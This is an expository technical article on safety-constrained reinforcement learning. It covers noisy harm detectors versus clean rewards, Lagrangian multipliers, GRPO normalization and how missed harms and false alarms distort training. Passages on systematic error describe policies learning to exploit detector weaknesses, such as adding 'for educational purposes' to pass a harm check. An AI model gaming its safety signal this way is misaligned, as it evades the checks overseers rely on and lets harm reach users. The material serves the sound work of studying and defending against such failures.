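# Noisy safety signals and clean reward signals in policy optimization

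## Reward signals, safety signals and how they differ

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely. Many systems trained this way can do a job well and cause damage at the same time. A robot arm can finish its task and burn out a motor, and a chatbot can answer a question in full and tell someone how to hurt themselves. Developers therefore often supply two numbers. The *reward* measures how well the task went, and the *cost* measures how much harm occurred or whether the system broke a safety rule. Training is designed to raise the reward while keeping the cost low.

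The safety signal is often noisier than the reward signal. A program can often check task success on every attempt. Harm may occur only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, detectors make mistakes, and people can disagree about whether the same response was harmful. A system trained on a clean reward signal and a noisy safety signal may learn more slowly than it should. It may also learn the wrong thing, which more training will not fix.

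### Policies and the policy gradient

The system under training is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a robot the action is a motor command. For a language model it may be the next word or word fragment, though many implementations treat the whole response as one action. Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s, and θ for the policy's adjustable parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the family of methods known as policy gradients to one line:

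Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The right-hand factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable. Ψ is a single number for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative. Only Ψ carries information about how good or bad the action was, so any error in Ψ directly affects the update.

The raw score is a poor choice for Ψ because if every response to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 10, the formula makes all of them more likely, even the mediocre ones. Implementations therefore subtract a *baseline*, such as the average score. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action scored than the policy's average. If the baseline depends only on the situation, subtracting it reduces the update's variance between batches of samples without changing its average direction.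 Variance is higher when scores are sparse, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Safety violations are usually a sparser signal than reward.

### A limit on harm and a price for breaking it

The standard way to state the problem with two numbers is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next, a reward and a cost for each step, and a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Let R(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average and C(π) the total cost. The problem is then to

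maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer picks. If the cost is 1 for an episode that breaks the rule and 0 for one that does not, d is simply a permitted violation rate. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set their limits this way, for example at 1% of episodes.

The limit applies to an average, so individual responses can still be harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, an early attempt to bring CMDPs to language models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first required every response to be harmless. They then replaced this requirement with a limit on the expected cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter version. Suppose a chatbot keeps receiving one borderline request. Answering breaks the rule but earns a reward of 1, while refusing earns 0. With d = 0.01, the best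 policy answers one time in a hundred, which is as often as the limit allows.

To find such a policy, most methods fold the limit into the objective with a *multiplier*, λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

This expression is the Lagrangian. While λ stays fixed, the policy faces an ordinary training problem in which each step pays the reward minus λ times the cost. Training alternates between two updates. A policy update raises that penalized reward. Then a multiplier update compares the cost with the limit and sets

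λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

with η as a step size. If cost is over the limit, λ goes up and harm becomes more expensive; if cost is under, λ comes down and the policy can chase reward again. Kushwaha and colleagues read λ as the price of violating the constraint. In the borderline-request case, answering is worth 1 − λ. Below a price of 1 the policy drifts towards answering, and the cost soon passes the limit. Above 1 it drifts towards refusing. The price that balances the two is exactly 1, though the alternating updates may swing around it for a long time. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations through and one that reacts too sharply makes the policy over-cautious, and that the method does not promise zero violations while training is under way.

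In practice nobody knows C(π). The multiplier update runs on the measured cost, whatever relation that number has to the true one.

### Critics, learned scorers and groups

Costs often arrive long after the action that caused them. A *critic* is a second network that learns to estimate the total reward or cost that will follow from a given state, or from a state and an action. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps two, a reward critic and a *cost critic*. Each yields its own advantage, and the policy update uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Bista gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic, with λ set to 4. Flying to a congested hotspot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, for a net of −0.4. Hovering has advantages of 2.8 and 0.2, for a net of 2.0, and moving to the charger has 0.7 and −0.5, for a net of 2.7. The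 action with the highest reward advantage therefore ranks last. This ranking is sensitive to errors in the cost critic. If it had estimated the hotspot's cost advantage at 0.5, the net would have been 3.2 and the riskiest action would have ranked first.

Often no program can score a language model's responses, so developers train a model to do it. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and to label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two comparisons were kept separate because they can conflict. For example, a thorough answer to a question about becoming a serial killer wins on helpfulness but loses on harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a *reward model*, a network that scores responses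 so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. In the usual formula, a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The harmlessness comparisons trained a *cost model* in the same way. The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, so zero on its scale separates harmful responses, which score above it, from harmless ones, which score below.

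Critics are expensive when the policy is a large language model, since each critic is typically another large network. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without one. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, each response i receives a score r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

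Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare events. Suppose the cost signal in a group of eight responses is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If four responses break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each violation is 1.0 above the mean after division. If only one does, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the violation is about 2.6 above the mean. A single false alarm is amplified by the same amount. If all eight responses have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training information about that signal. A group is *active* for a signal if the signal takes more than one value in it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, reports that inactive groups are common even when the scores are correct, and one GRPO variant discards them.

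### Two vocabularies for the same mistake

The *violation rate* p is the true share of responses that break the safety rule. A safety label can be wrong in two ways. A *missed harm* is a harmful response labeled safe, and m is the share of harmful responses that are missed. A *false alarm* is a safe response labeled harmful, and f is the share of safe responses that are false alarms.

The plainer terms are useful because "false positive" has opposite meanings in the two bodies of work that matter most here. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, automatic graders compare a mathematical answer with an answer key or run generated code against tests. The graders are meant to detect correct answers, so a false positive is a wrong solution that earns a reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) both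 use the term this way. In safety work, detectors are meant to find harm, so a false positive is a harmless conversation that sets off the detector. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses this second meaning when it describes tolerating some false positives in order to catch more unsafe conversations.

| What happened | Term in work on graders | Term in safety work | Term used here |
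|---|---|---|---|
| A bad response passes as good | false positive | false negative | missed harm (rate m) |
| A good response counts as bad | false negative | false positive | false alarm (rate f) |

A reader who applies a finding about "false positives" from one field to the other without translating the term will get it backwards. *Youden's index*, J = 1 − m − f, is the same in both fields because it subtracts both error rates, so swapping their names changes nothing. Rad and colleagues describe it as a checker's net power to discriminate. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and below 0 the checker is more misleading than a coin flip.

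### Four separate defects

People often use "noise" to describe at least four different problems with a safety signal, each of which can occur without the others.

*Rarity* can leave little to learn from even when every label is correct. Suppose a detector is always right, everyone accepts its labels, and the chatbot breaks the rule in 1% of its responses whatever the prompt. A batch of 100 responses still has a 37% chance of containing no violation. A GRPO group of eight is active for the cost, meaning its responses don't all receive the same cost, only 7.7% of the time. By comparison, a task with a 70% success rate gives active groups 94% of the time. Collecting more responses, or choosing prompts that provoke more violations, helps directly.

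*Random error* is a labelling mistake whose probability depends only on whether the response is truly harmful, and not on any other feature of the response. Suppose half of all responses break the rule and a tired annotator presses the wrong key one time in ten. Then m and f are both 0.10. No wording makes a harmful response more likely to be missed, so the policy has nothing to exploit. Egashira and colleagues point out that error rates of this kind stay constant throughout training. Repeated labelling reduces random error. If three such annotators make mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of responses.

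*Systematic error* depends on a feature of the response. For example, a detector might pass anything containing the words "for educational purposes" but make no other errors. If 2% of harmful responses contain the phrase at the start of training, m is 0.02, a fifth of the tired annotator's. If the policy learns to add the phrase to every response, m rises to 1. Using three copies of the detector doesn't help, because they all make the same error. Gupta and Joshi report language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, and string-matching checkers that make the opposite error, rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". They add that a wrongly generous verdict is exploitable only if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An error rate measured before training is not enough to determine whether that condition holds.

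*Disagreement* can arise even when competent judges make no mistakes. Suppose a lonely user tells a chatbot that it is better company than people. The chatbot thanks the user warmly, then suggests calling a friend. One clinician considers the warmth a kindness that keeps the user listening; another thinks it feeds the attachment. Both would give the same verdict if asked again. Adding a third clinician would produce a majority but would not show that anyone had erred. The rates m and f assume that a response either is or isn't harmful, which is what the clinicians dispute here. Such disagreement is not unusual; clinicians who scored ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed on 71–77% of them. Some builders of safety classifiers allow for it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system, Qwen3Guard, that adds a third label, "controversial", for content that is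 safe or unsafe depending on whose rules apply.

Random slips and sincere disagreement between labelers can look identical in the data because both appear as mismatched labels. Asking the same people to label the items again can distinguish them, since most slips disappear the second time while most disagreements remain.

### A chatbot that breaks a rule once in a hundred responses

In our running example, a chatbot breaks a safety rule in 1% of its responses (p = 0.01). Its detector misses 30% of those responses (m = 0.30) and falsely flags 5% of the safe ones (f = 0.05). Youden's index is 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65.

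Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are safe. The detector flags 70 of the harmful ones and 495 of the safe ones, 565 flags in all. The flagged rate is therefore 5.65%, more than five times the true rate. Only 70 of the 565 flags are right, about 12%. In general

flagged rate = p (1 − m) + (1 − p) f = f + J p

and the right-hand form shows where the trouble lies. The false-alarm rate sits underneath the measurement as a floor. A perfectly safe chatbot would still show 5%, and halving the true violation rate would move the reading from 5.65% only to about 5.33%.

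So a detector with a J of 0.65 can be wrong in seven flags out of eight, because J describes only the detector, while the share of correct flags also depends on how common harm is. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent are also rare in OpenAI's own traffic, where the company estimated that they appear in 0.05% of messages. At that prevalence, about 0.7% of the flags from the detector in the running example would be correct.

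Even if the detector made no errors, the violation rate would be harder to estimate with good relative precision than the success rate, because violations are rare. For a rate p estimated from n responses, the standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p) / (n p)). With 1,000 responses and a true violation rate of 1%, that is √(0.99 / 10), or about 31%. For a task that the chatbot completes 70% of the time, it is √(0.30 / 700), or about 2%. Estimating the violation rate with the same relative precision as the success rate would take 231,000 responses.

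The violation rate is noisier than the success rate in relative terms but less noisy in absolute terms, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points compared with 1.4. Which measure matters depends on the question. With a perfect detector, 1,000 responses are enough to confirm that violations are below 5%. But limits on harm tend to be close to the rates they govern. If the limit is 0.5%, the chatbot's true violation rate of 1% is double the limit, but the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a sample of 1,000 responses will fairly often make the chatbot look compliant.

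### When the safety signal is the better one

In the running example, the safety signal is noisier than the reward signal by design, but some real systems have the opposite imbalance. Many safety rules for machines are exact. Kushwaha and colleagues list limits on the torque in a robot's joints, a minimum distance between an autonomous car and its surroundings, and the altitude band in which a drone may fly. Software can check these rules by comparing an instrument's reading with the limit. Girgis and colleagues built a test environment in which an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid and incurs a cost when it steps on lava or lets its battery fall below 10%. Violations there cannot be mislabeled, though they may become rare as the agent improves.

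Task rewards can be vague. As training moves from mathematics and code into medicine, science and open-ended writing, graders rely on rubrics and language-model judges, and Gupta and Joshi observe that the errors then include badly chosen criteria as well as wrong verdicts. Even in mathematics, four configurations of widely used answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers equal in value to the key. In the method of Dai and colleagues, the helpfulness and harm scores both come from crowdworkers' opinions, so finding out which is cleaner requires measurement.

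The assumption that the cost is the worse measure therefore has to be checked case by case, and sometimes rule by rule within one system. In another example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a policy that plans medical treatment may have to respect a maximum dose and keep the probability of death below a threshold. Software can verify the dose exactly before anyone administers the drug, but the probability of death is an estimate that no single patient's outcome can confirm.

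## What theory says about rare violations and wrong labels

A policy with one parameter can show most of the effects that rare violations and random label errors have on training. The policy answers a prompt harmfully with probability p and safely with probability 1 − p. Its parameter is the logit z = log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of harm, which training should lower. The cost is 1 for the harmful response and 0 for the safe one, and we first assume that every label is correct.

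### What rarity does to the gradient

The average cost is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). Training has to estimate that slope from samples. For each sampled response, the policy gradient multiplies the cost minus a baseline by the derivative of the response's log-probability. With the average cost p as the baseline, only two products are possible:

| Response | Probability | Cost minus baseline | Derivative | Product |
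|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | p | 1 − p | 1 − p | (1 − p)² |
| safe | 1 − p | −p | −p | p² |

The average product is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), so the estimate is correct on average. Its variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ − p²(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample:

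SNR = √(p(1 − p)) / |1 − 2p|

For a violation rate of 1%, the SNR is √0.0099 / 0.98, or about 0.10. For a task that the policy fails 30% of the time, it is √0.21 / 0.40, or about 1.15. The number of samples needed for a given relative precision grows as 1/SNR², so estimating the rare signal takes about 127 times as many. For example, estimating the slope with a standard error of half its size takes about 3 samples for the task and 388 for the violation.

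The noise comes from the difference in size between the products. At p = 0.01, a harmful response contributes 0.98 and a safe one 0.0001, while the correct average is 0.0099. A batch of 100 often contains no violations, which makes the update about a hundredth of the right size. Three violations make it about three times too large. With one logit, the update never points the wrong way. In a large network, the same samples also move every other parameter, and the noise in those movements can point in any direction.

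Subtracting a baseline, the usual way to reduce variance, hardly helps with the violation signal. Without a baseline, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.65 for the task and 0.10 for the violation. Adding one nearly doubles the task's ratio but leaves the violation's almost unchanged. Raising the multiplier λ doesn't help either, because it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

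Policies with more than one parameter face the same difficulty. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a bound for scores that are zero except when an event of probability ε occurs. In every direction of parameter space, the average of a single-sample gradient estimate is at most √ε times its root-mean-square, so the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε. The proof is about rare successes, but the same argument applies to rare violations. It uses no baseline and assumes that the policy has not yet moved far from its starting point. For methods that compare responses within a group, the same paper notes that G responses all receive the same binary score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a response scores 1. At a violation rate of 1%, a group needs 69 responses to have an even chance of containing both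 scores.

As training makes violations rarer, the gradient becomes harder to estimate. In the one-logit policy, 1/SNR² is about 97 at a violation rate of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many samples for the same relative precision. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a related effect for ordinary rewards in control problems. They computed the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared size of the true gradient, with exact results for linear and polynomial systems. This ratio typically rose as the policy approached its optimum, in some cases without bound. Training on exact gradients could reach a nearly deterministic policy, while training on sampled gradients often failed to converge. The noise in their case comes from the policy exploring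 less, but it shows that a clean reward signal can become noisy too. In the one-logit formula, a task with 99% success has the same SNR, 0.10, as a 1% violation rate.

### How label error weakens the multiplier

If labels are wrong at random, with missed-harm rate m and false-alarm rate f, the expected measured cost is f + J·p, which is the flagged rate in the running example. Epidemiologists have long used this relation to correct disease counts for test errors, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The slope J and the offset f have separate effects on training.

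If the true violation rate changes by a small amount, the measured cost changes by J times as much. The gradient of the penalized objective is therefore

∇R − λJ ∇C

and the multiplier acts as though it were λJ. With J = 0.65, a λ of 4 does the work of 2.6. The offset is the same for every policy, so it has no slope and drops out. Single false alarms still push down harmless responses, but once training subtracts the mean cost those pushes cancel on average.

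Whether the weakened penalty matters depends on how λ is set. In the borderline-request case, a developer who fixes λ at 1.2 expects the policy to refuse, since answering is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and refusing is worth 0. With the noisy detector, answering is worth 1 − 1.2 × 0.65 = 0.22, so even a fully trained policy answers every time. An adaptive multiplier can correct this particular fault by rising to 1/0.65, or about 1.54, where answering and refusing are again worth the same.

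GRPO complicates this because it also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that random label error multiplies the expected gradient by exactly J if the method only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to J·σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true labels and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. In the running example, σ is 0.099 and σ̃ is 0.231 because the false alarms make the labels vary far more than the behavior does. The factor is therefore 0.28, compared with 0.65 without the division. Subtracting f from each label and dividing by J makes the labels correct on average, but standardizing them afterwards undoes this correction, so it requires a different normalization.

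Label error also adds variance. With m = 0.30 and f = 0.05, the SNR of the one-logit policy at a 1% violation rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08, which raises the number of samples needed by about half. This increase is small compared with the factor of 127 from rarity. But the model understates the harm from false alarms because it has only one safe response. A real chatbot has many safe responses with different wording, and in the running example seven of every eight flags wrongly lower the probability of one of them.

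### How label error moves the limit

The offset matters as soon as training compares the measured cost with the limit d. Training is trying to enforce f + J·p ≤ d, which for J > 0 means

p ≤ (d − f) / J

The labels impose this limit on real harm, even if the designer wrote down a different one. For a written limit of 2%, the imposed limit is as follows.

| False alarms f | Missed harms m | J | Highest true violation rate that passes |
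|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | none |

In the last row, a policy that never causes harm still has a measured cost of 5%, so each update adds at least η × 0.03 to the multiplier, which never stops growing. The standard theory rules this out by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the condition to guarantee that the best multiplier is finite, and *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls it mild, since designers usually know of such a policy. A chatbot that refuses everything is one example when the labels are correct, but with this detector even its measured cost exceeds the limit.

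As λ climbs, the policy gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in p, but still doesn't meet the constraint. Some implementations cap the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, confines it to a fixed range when aligning a language model. A cap stops the divergence, but λ would then stay at the cap and the limit would no longer influence training. Problems begin before the limit becomes impossible to meet, because less slack raises the bound on the best multiplier. That bound is the reward given up by moving to the policy with slack, divided by the slack. If d is 0.06 and f is 0.05, the slack of an always-refusing chatbot falls from 0.06 to 0.01, and the bound is six times as high.

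Missed harms cause the opposite failure. If f = 0, m = 0.5 and the limit is 1%, the measured rate reaches the limit when the true rate is 2%, so the multiplier stops rising while harm still occurs at twice the permitted rate. This failure is harder to notice because the logs look the same as they would if training had worked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the same false compliance for learned costs that are not binary. A model fitted to people's comparisons misses the long tail of very harmful outcomes and underestimates the average, so an unsafe policy appears to be under its limit.

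In the fourth row of the table, almost exactly the intended 2% gets through because the two errors happen to cancel. The measured and true rates agree only at p = f / (f + m), which is about 14% for the detector in the running example. The detector understates harm above that rate and overstates it below, and a limit on rare harm will nearly always be below that rate.

If the error rates are known, the limit d can be replaced with f + J·d. With the running example's detector, a true limit of 2% becomes 6.3%. Equivalently, one can estimate the true rate as (measured rate − f) / J. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for scores from language-model judges. The correction is exact in theory, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that its variance grows as 1/J². When harm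 is rare, a small error in f can also greatly distort the estimate. If f is really 0.045 and the developer believes it is 0.05, a true violation rate of 1% comes out as 0.24%. Measuring f with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes 47,500 responses already known to be safe.

The formula cannot correct for missed violations when the detector flags nothing, because a measured rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less for any f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, a batch from a deployed transaction agent in which a language-model judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that applying one set of error rates to two models can bias the comparison, and even reverse it, if the judge's accuracy differs between them. This problem may arise when comparing a policy before and after training.

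### An equation for the decline of bad responses

Rad and colleagues studied where training ends up, which the gradient at one moment doesn't show. They treated GRPO as a flow of probability between good and bad responses. Their *mean-field* analysis follows the average path of training and leaves out the randomness of individual batches. They wrote it for automatic graders of code, and we restate it below in terms of harmful responses, missed harms and false alarms.

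The derivation takes three steps. Harmful and safe responses differ by J in their average label, so after division by the standard deviation their average advantages differ by J/σ(p). The expected push on the logit is this gap times p(1 − p), because training learns from contrast and needs both kinds of response. Converting a change in the logit into a change in probability brings in a second p(1 − p). The result is

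dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · [p(1 − p)]²

where t counts updates, η is the learning rate and σ(p)² = (f + J·p)(1 − f − J·p) is the variance of the noisy labels.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J > 0, harmful responses decline towards zero from any starting mixture. If J = 0, as with a detector that flags 30% of harmful responses and 30% of safe ones, the mixture does not change systematically. If J < 0, harmful responses come to dominate. The base rate of harm does not affect the direction. The detector in the running example is wrong in seven flags out of eight, but it still moves the policy away from harm on average because it is more likely to flag any given harmful response than any given safe one.

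Rad and colleagues summarize the regime J > 0 as noise changing the rate of learning and not its fate, with J = 0.5 roughly doubling the number of steps. The doubling leaves out σ(p), which matters most when harm is nearly gone. Without false alarms, σ(p) shrinks along with p, and for small p the equation becomes

dp/dt ≈ −η√J · p^(3/2), so that p ≈ 4 / (η²J t²)

With false alarms, σ(p) cannot fall below σ₀ = √(f(1 − f)), and

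dp/dt ≈ −(ηJ/σ₀) · p², so that p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJ t)

False alarms slow the final decay of the violation rate from 1/t² to 1/t. Standardization normally amplifies the signal from each violation more as violations become rarer. False alarms keep the labels varying after the behavior has stopped varying, so this amplification ceases. Missed harms don't have this effect. The table shows solutions of the equation for three detectors, with time in units of 1/η.

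| Detector | From 1% to 0.1% harmful | From 0.1% to 0.01% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 43 | 137 |
| m = 0.35, f = 0 | 54 | 170 |
| m = 0.30, f = 0.05 | 308 | 3,020 |

The last two detectors have the same J of 0.65, but the second tenfold reduction is about 18 times slower with the one that misses five points less harm and raises five points more false alarms. Under this theory, a safety team that accepts more false alarms to catch more harm may take longer to remove the last harms.

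That conclusion depends on group size. The analysis uses the standard deviation across all possible responses, while GRPO uses the standard deviation within each sampled group. In a group of G responses, a lone flagged response has an advantage of √(G − 1), no matter how rare violations become. The amplification that produces the 1/t² decay therefore stops once most groups contain no violation, and the decay becomes 1/t even with perfect labels. When harm is very rare and groups have eight responses, the noisy detector in the last row gives about 61% of the speed of a perfect one, averaged over the possible groups, and the detector whose only errors are missed harms gives 65%. The large penalty for false alarms arises only with groups of hundreds or thousands, or with methods that standardize over an equally large batch.

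The relative harm of the two errors also depends on the starting point. In one of their coding experiments with J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues found that accepting bad solutions did slightly more damage than rejecting good ones. They read this as support for the result on decay, but it contradicts that result, which implies that rejecting good responses does more damage. The equation can still account for the finding. If two detectors have the same error rates but with m and f exchanged, their σ(p) is equal at p = 0.5. Below that, training is slower with the detector that has more false alarms, and above it, training is slower with the one that misses more harms. The coding model began with about 87% bad solutions, whereas safety training usually begins with p far below 0.5.

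### Which assumptions fail for safety labels

The equation assumes random errors, fixed error rates, no penalty for moving away from the original model, and a single training signal, but safety training can violate all four assumptions.

Many pipelines for language models add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The rate of harmful responses then settles where the effect of the labels balances the effect of the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that when J > 0, this rate lies between zero and the reference policy's violation rate. For a reference rate of 1% and a penalty weight of 0.02η, their equation gives a final violation rate of 0.15% with perfect labels and 0.49% with the running example's detector. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors lead to a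 strictly worse endpoint for GRPO with a KL penalty, so more training doesn't close the gap.

Random error is the least plausible assumption for a safety detector. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that the error rates in human and AI feedback vary from response to response, because plain breaches of an instruction are easy to label and trade-offs between two reasonable answers are hard. When m and f are replaced by rates that depend on the response, the offset no longer cancels, and the policy can lower its measured cost by moving to responses with a lower false-alarm rate or a higher missed-harm rate. For example, suppose the detector that passes anything containing "for educational purposes" also falsely flags 5% of the safe responses without the phrase. With m = 0.02 at the start, J is at least 0.93, but the measured cost is 0 for a harmful response with the phrase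 and averages 0.05 for a safe one without it. Training on this cost favors the phrase, and harmful and safe responses that contain it have the same measured cost. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of such exploitable errors under group-relative training as the largest gap in the field. The evidence so far comes from training runs. Egashira and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and found that the initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to exploit real language-model judges.

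The error rates would drift even if the policy never learned to fool the detector. Say half of a chatbot's harmful responses are blatant, with m = 0.1, and half are subtle, with m = 0.9, while f is 0.05. At the start, the overall m is 0.5 and J is 0.45. Training removes the blatant responses much faster, so most of the remaining harm is subtle. As m approaches 0.9, J approaches 0.05, and the unchanged detector becomes nearly useless for the harm that is left. Rad and colleagues let J vary with time, and their equation then gives the direction of change at each moment, but they held the error rates fixed in their experiments.

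The single-signal assumption does not hold when reward and safety are separate signals. If the reward favors the harmful response, the policy moves away from harm only when λJ exceeds the extra reward for that response, so a positive J is not enough. An adaptive multiplier can make λ large enough, but it stops rising once the measured cost meets the limit d. If the reward keeps favoring harm and the limit is attainable, training therefore settles near a true violation rate of (d − f)/J, which depends on both error rates however long training runs.

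## What theory says about weighing an exact measure against an inexact one

Many pipelines have neither a limit on the cost nor an adaptive multiplier. They combine the two signals with a fixed weight and favor whatever scores best, and the cost is often a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no label. A small worked example shows that noise in the safety signal need not make such a procedure favor reward over safety. When the procedure does favor reward, the cause is usually how the developer or the algorithm responds to the noise.

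### Picking the best of n candidates

Suppose a developer draws n candidate responses and keeps one. Each has a quality R and a harm C, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The developer sees R exactly but sees harm only as C + ε, where ε is random error with a variance of 3. Observed harm therefore has a variance of 4, of which real harm makes up a quarter. Statisticians call this share the *reliability* of the measurement. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest score

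S = R − w (C + ε)

where w is the weight on harm. The variance of S is 1 + 4w². On average, the best of n normal draws lies m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its value as about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. A candidate that scores one point above average has, on average, 1/(1 + 4w²) more quality and w/(1 + 4w²) less harm. Multiplying by the winner's expected lead, m_n √(1 + 4w²), gives

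gain in quality = m_n / √(1 + 4w²)

gain in safety = w · m_n / √(1 + 4w²)

where the gain in safety is the average reduction in true harm. The table gives both in units of m_n.

| Measurement of harm | Weight w | Gain in quality | Gain in safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| noisy | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| noisy | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| noisy | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
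| noisy | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With w = 1, noise cuts the reward and safety gains from 0.71 to 0.45 each but leaves them equal, because their ratio is w at any noise level. Both gains fall because the error scrambles the ranking, so a candidate that is both good and safe can be rejected after an unlucky reading. Matching the best of 16 candidates chosen with exact measurement would take more than 200 candidates with the noisy measurement.

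The tilt toward quality appears when the weight changes in response to the noise. Some pipelines divide each signal by its observed spread so that neither dominates, much as GRPO divides by a group's standard deviation. Observed harm has a standard deviation of 2, so dividing by it sets w to 0.5. Quality then returns to 0.71, its value when harm is measured exactly, but the gain in safety falls to 0.35. Most of the observed spread in harm is error, and the division shrinks the real differences in harm along with the error.

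A developer who wants the largest possible R − C should go further and use w = 0.25. Only a quarter of the variance in the harm readings reflects true harm, so the best estimate of true harm is a quarter of the reading, and the best estimate of R − C is R − 0.25 (C + ε). Whatever the amount of noise, the best weight equals the reliability. Here, w = 0.25 yields a total of 1.12, of which safety contributes only 0.22. Using w = 1 yields 0.89, a lower total than ignoring harm altogether.

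The smaller weight is acceptable if extra quality can make up for harm. Suppose instead that the developer requires a true gain in safety of 0.4 and wants as much quality as possible beyond that. With exact measurement, w = 0.44 meets the requirement and leaves a gain in quality of 0.92. With noisy measurement, w must rise to 0.67, and the gain in quality falls to 0.60. Noise therefore lowers the best weight when the developer trades harm against quality at a fixed rate, but raises it when the developer must reach a fixed level of safety.

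These figures are optimistic because they assume that quality and harm are unrelated. If more useful responses also tend to be more harmful, with a correlation of 0.5, exact measurement and w = 1 give gains of 0.50 in both quality and safety. At the same weight, noise again reduces both equally, to 0.25. Dividing by the observed spreads now gives a gain of 0.61 in quality and none in safety. The weight that maximizes R − C is now one third, which gives 0.79 in quality and −0.16 in safety. The chosen response is then more harmful, on average, than one picked at random.

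Even when the weight stays the same, noise can bias the choice if it is greater for some candidates than for others. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an extreme example from auctions. Ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, and one knows it exactly. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, in the developer's problem, harm readings might be exact for 8 of 16 candidates and noisy for the other 8. With w = 1, the winner then comes from the noisy half about three times in four, so selection favors the kinds of response whose harm is hardest to measure.

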